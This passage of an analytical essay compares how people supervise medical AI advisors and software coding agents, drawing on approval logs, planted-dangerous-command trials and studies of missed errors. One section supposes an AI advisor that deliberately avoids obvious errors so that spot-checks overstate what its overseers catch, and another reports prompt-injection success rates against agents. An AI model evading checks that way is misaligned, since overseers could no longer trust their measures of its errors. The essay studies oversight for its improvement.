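The prediction about trainees would be wrong if the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, because the doctors there were highly experienced. To test the prediction, researchers need scores from trainees who learned without AI, and there may soon be few such trainees.

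Sign-off is likely to last because laws and hospital rules require it, but almost nothing requires hospitals to find out whether the checking works. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of doctors and nurses said they verified AI output. But only 27% knew of a published AI policy at their workplace, and 35% of those, or about one clinician in ten overall, knew of guidelines for validating the output.

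The last prediction is the least certain. There is good evidence that programs become less accurate with different patients, but a sudden run of obvious mistakes might make doctors more careful.

### What happens when people supervise AI agents

The best evidence from outside medicine comes from software development. Many developers now use AI agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, and the software logs when a user approves or interrupts an action.

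Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses such logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

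The first trend looks like declining oversight and the second like closer attention. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users catch more errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they gave context or corrections in about 3% of turns. A user who is asked to approve every step can stop a bad action by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

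Some of the decline in supervision was probably sensible. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often users miss errors, which the logs do not show. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

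Anthropic's figures also show how little the testers would have added to the automated check:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the check or the testers rejected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, versus 15% of those it blocked.

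The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers normally are. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. It compared how many dangerous commands each method stopped, but not how many harmless ones each would have blocked by mistake.

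Ordinary users also seem to approve commands almost by habit. They approved 97% of individual requests, although most of these were probably safe, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, not because they found an error. Still, the difference is some evidence that people pay more attention when they have a few important decisions to make than when they have hundreds of small ones.

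In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, and in some tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests did not detect. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

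Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. If the same is true of doctors, years of using an AI advisor will not replace the ability to diagnose patients without one.

The experiment also suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, doctors may not stay alert for long after a software update causes an obvious mistake, which would make the fifth prediction more likely.

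Developers have also found ways to supervise agents without watching every step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one developer described blocking an agent from certain directories and commands in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight starts as early as configuration and planning. A hospital could stop an AI from ordering certain drugs in the same way, but such rules can't prevent a wrong diagnosis.

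In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervision demanding even when their workload had decreased. The study advises managers to count supervision as work and leave enough time for it. A hospital that buys AI to save time may be reluctant to do so.

### How far the comparison holds

The strongest reason to apply the medical record to AI is that the people doing the checking have the same limits. The participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 study, the Boston radiologists and Anthropic's testers did very different work, but all missed many rare problems. Hospitals and software companies also have similar incentives, because both gain immediately when people check faster, while the harm from a missed error comes later or falls on someone else.

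The medical pattern, in which formal approval outlasts real checking, should not be extended to every profession. It did not hold in software, where Anthropic made an automated check the default on several of its plans in August 2026, so many users no longer approve each action. The prediction may still hold in medicine, because hospitals are less free to drop a doctor's signature.

AI advisors may be harder to oversee than ECG software. An ECG program does one job, so a cardiologist can learn where it tends to fail. A language model answers questions about skin disease, drug doses and chest pain, and doing well on one is weak evidence that it will do well on another. It can also generate arguments for its answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians mostly gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Studies of older machines that printed only a few words may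 therefore underestimate how often AI will mislead doctors.

Frequent updates make it even harder to learn an advisor's weaknesses, because a new model may replace the old one just after a doctor has learned what it gets wrong. At the Los Angeles hospital, one version of the ECG software stayed in use for at least seven years. By contrast, Anthropic's February analysis refers to Claude Opus 4.5, and its August article refers to Claude Opus 5.

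Many hospitals already share errors because they use the same ECG software, so the shared errors of AI advisors differ only in degree. If 100 hospitals rely on one model, they will make the same mistakes at the same time, though not necessarily more mistakes than if each had its own model. A second opinion from a colleague who consulted the same model then adds little. But a developer who finds an error can correct it everywhere at once.

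Of the differences between older diagnostic programs and AI advisors, accuracy most weakens the case for human checking. The median ECG program of 1991 was less accurate than cardiologists, so a cardiologist who overruled it was often right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered 83% of questions correctly with advice from a system that used Llama 4, a fairly weak model. With GPT-5, the same system correctly answered 93% of the larger set from which those questions came. Doctors who overrule an advisor this accurate will often be wrong.

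### An advisor that might mislead

AI safety researchers ask whether an advanced AI might pursue its own aims and mislead the people who oversee it. The medical record contains almost no evidence on this question, because doctors have not had to guard against instruments that try to deceive them. An ECG program, for example, has no aims, so its errors do not depend on who is checking.

Suppose a doctor catches 90% of an AI advisor's obvious errors and 20% of its subtle ones. If half of the errors are obvious, she catches 55% overall, and a test with a similar mix of planted errors will show this. But an advisor that meant to mislead her would avoid obvious errors, and she would then catch only 20%. The test would still give 55%, so the hospital would think she was catching almost three times the share of errors that she was.

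Something similar could happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train a model to give answers that human reviewers approve of, the training may remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

Other people can also use an AI for their own ends. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 72% of clinicians worried that sponsored content could bias AI tools, for example towards a sponsor's drug. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, such attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with its automatic reviewer switched on, and in none of 720 attempts against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer switched on. A doctor who checks only for honest mistakes may miss advice that someone has deliberately made convincing.

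### Three views on declining oversight

Some people see the decline in checking as a loss that hospitals and developers should reverse. Tanner quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Poon wants the profession to decide which skills doctors need to keep. Dissanayake and colleagues hope to develop ways to draw users' attention back at the right moment.

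This view holds only if careful human checking catches enough serious errors to justify the effort. The Swedish ECG records support this, since physicians corrected more than half of the software's false reports. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so restoring that level of attention would achieve little.

Anthropic holds that people can reasonably supervise machines less as the machines improve. In its February analysis, it argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. Supervising less is safe only if someone knows how reliable the machine is on the cases at hand and people notice problems in time to correct them.

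These assumptions are easier to defend in software than in medicine. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform were irreversible, and a developer can often restore an earlier version of the code, but a doctor cannot undo an unnecessary operation. Even in software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A more optimistic view is that professions adapt. Nabil Chehade, the surgeon who once worried about colleagues trained in keyhole surgery, told Tanner that "history repeats itself" and that doctors will find solutions if they work towards them. Theo Zanos, who leads health AI at Northwell Health, points out that radiologists are scarcer than ever, ten years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon displace them.

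The shortage shows that radiologists kept their jobs, but not that they check machines well. Chehade's example is more relevant, but it applies only if AI, like keyhole surgery, becomes able to deal with its own failures. The optimistic view also assumes that professions adapt before the failures do much harm, and adaptation to older instruments was sometimes quick and sometimes slow. Germany made the testing of thermometers compulsory three years after finding them faulty, but American doctors took more than fifty years to agree on how to record diastolic pressure.
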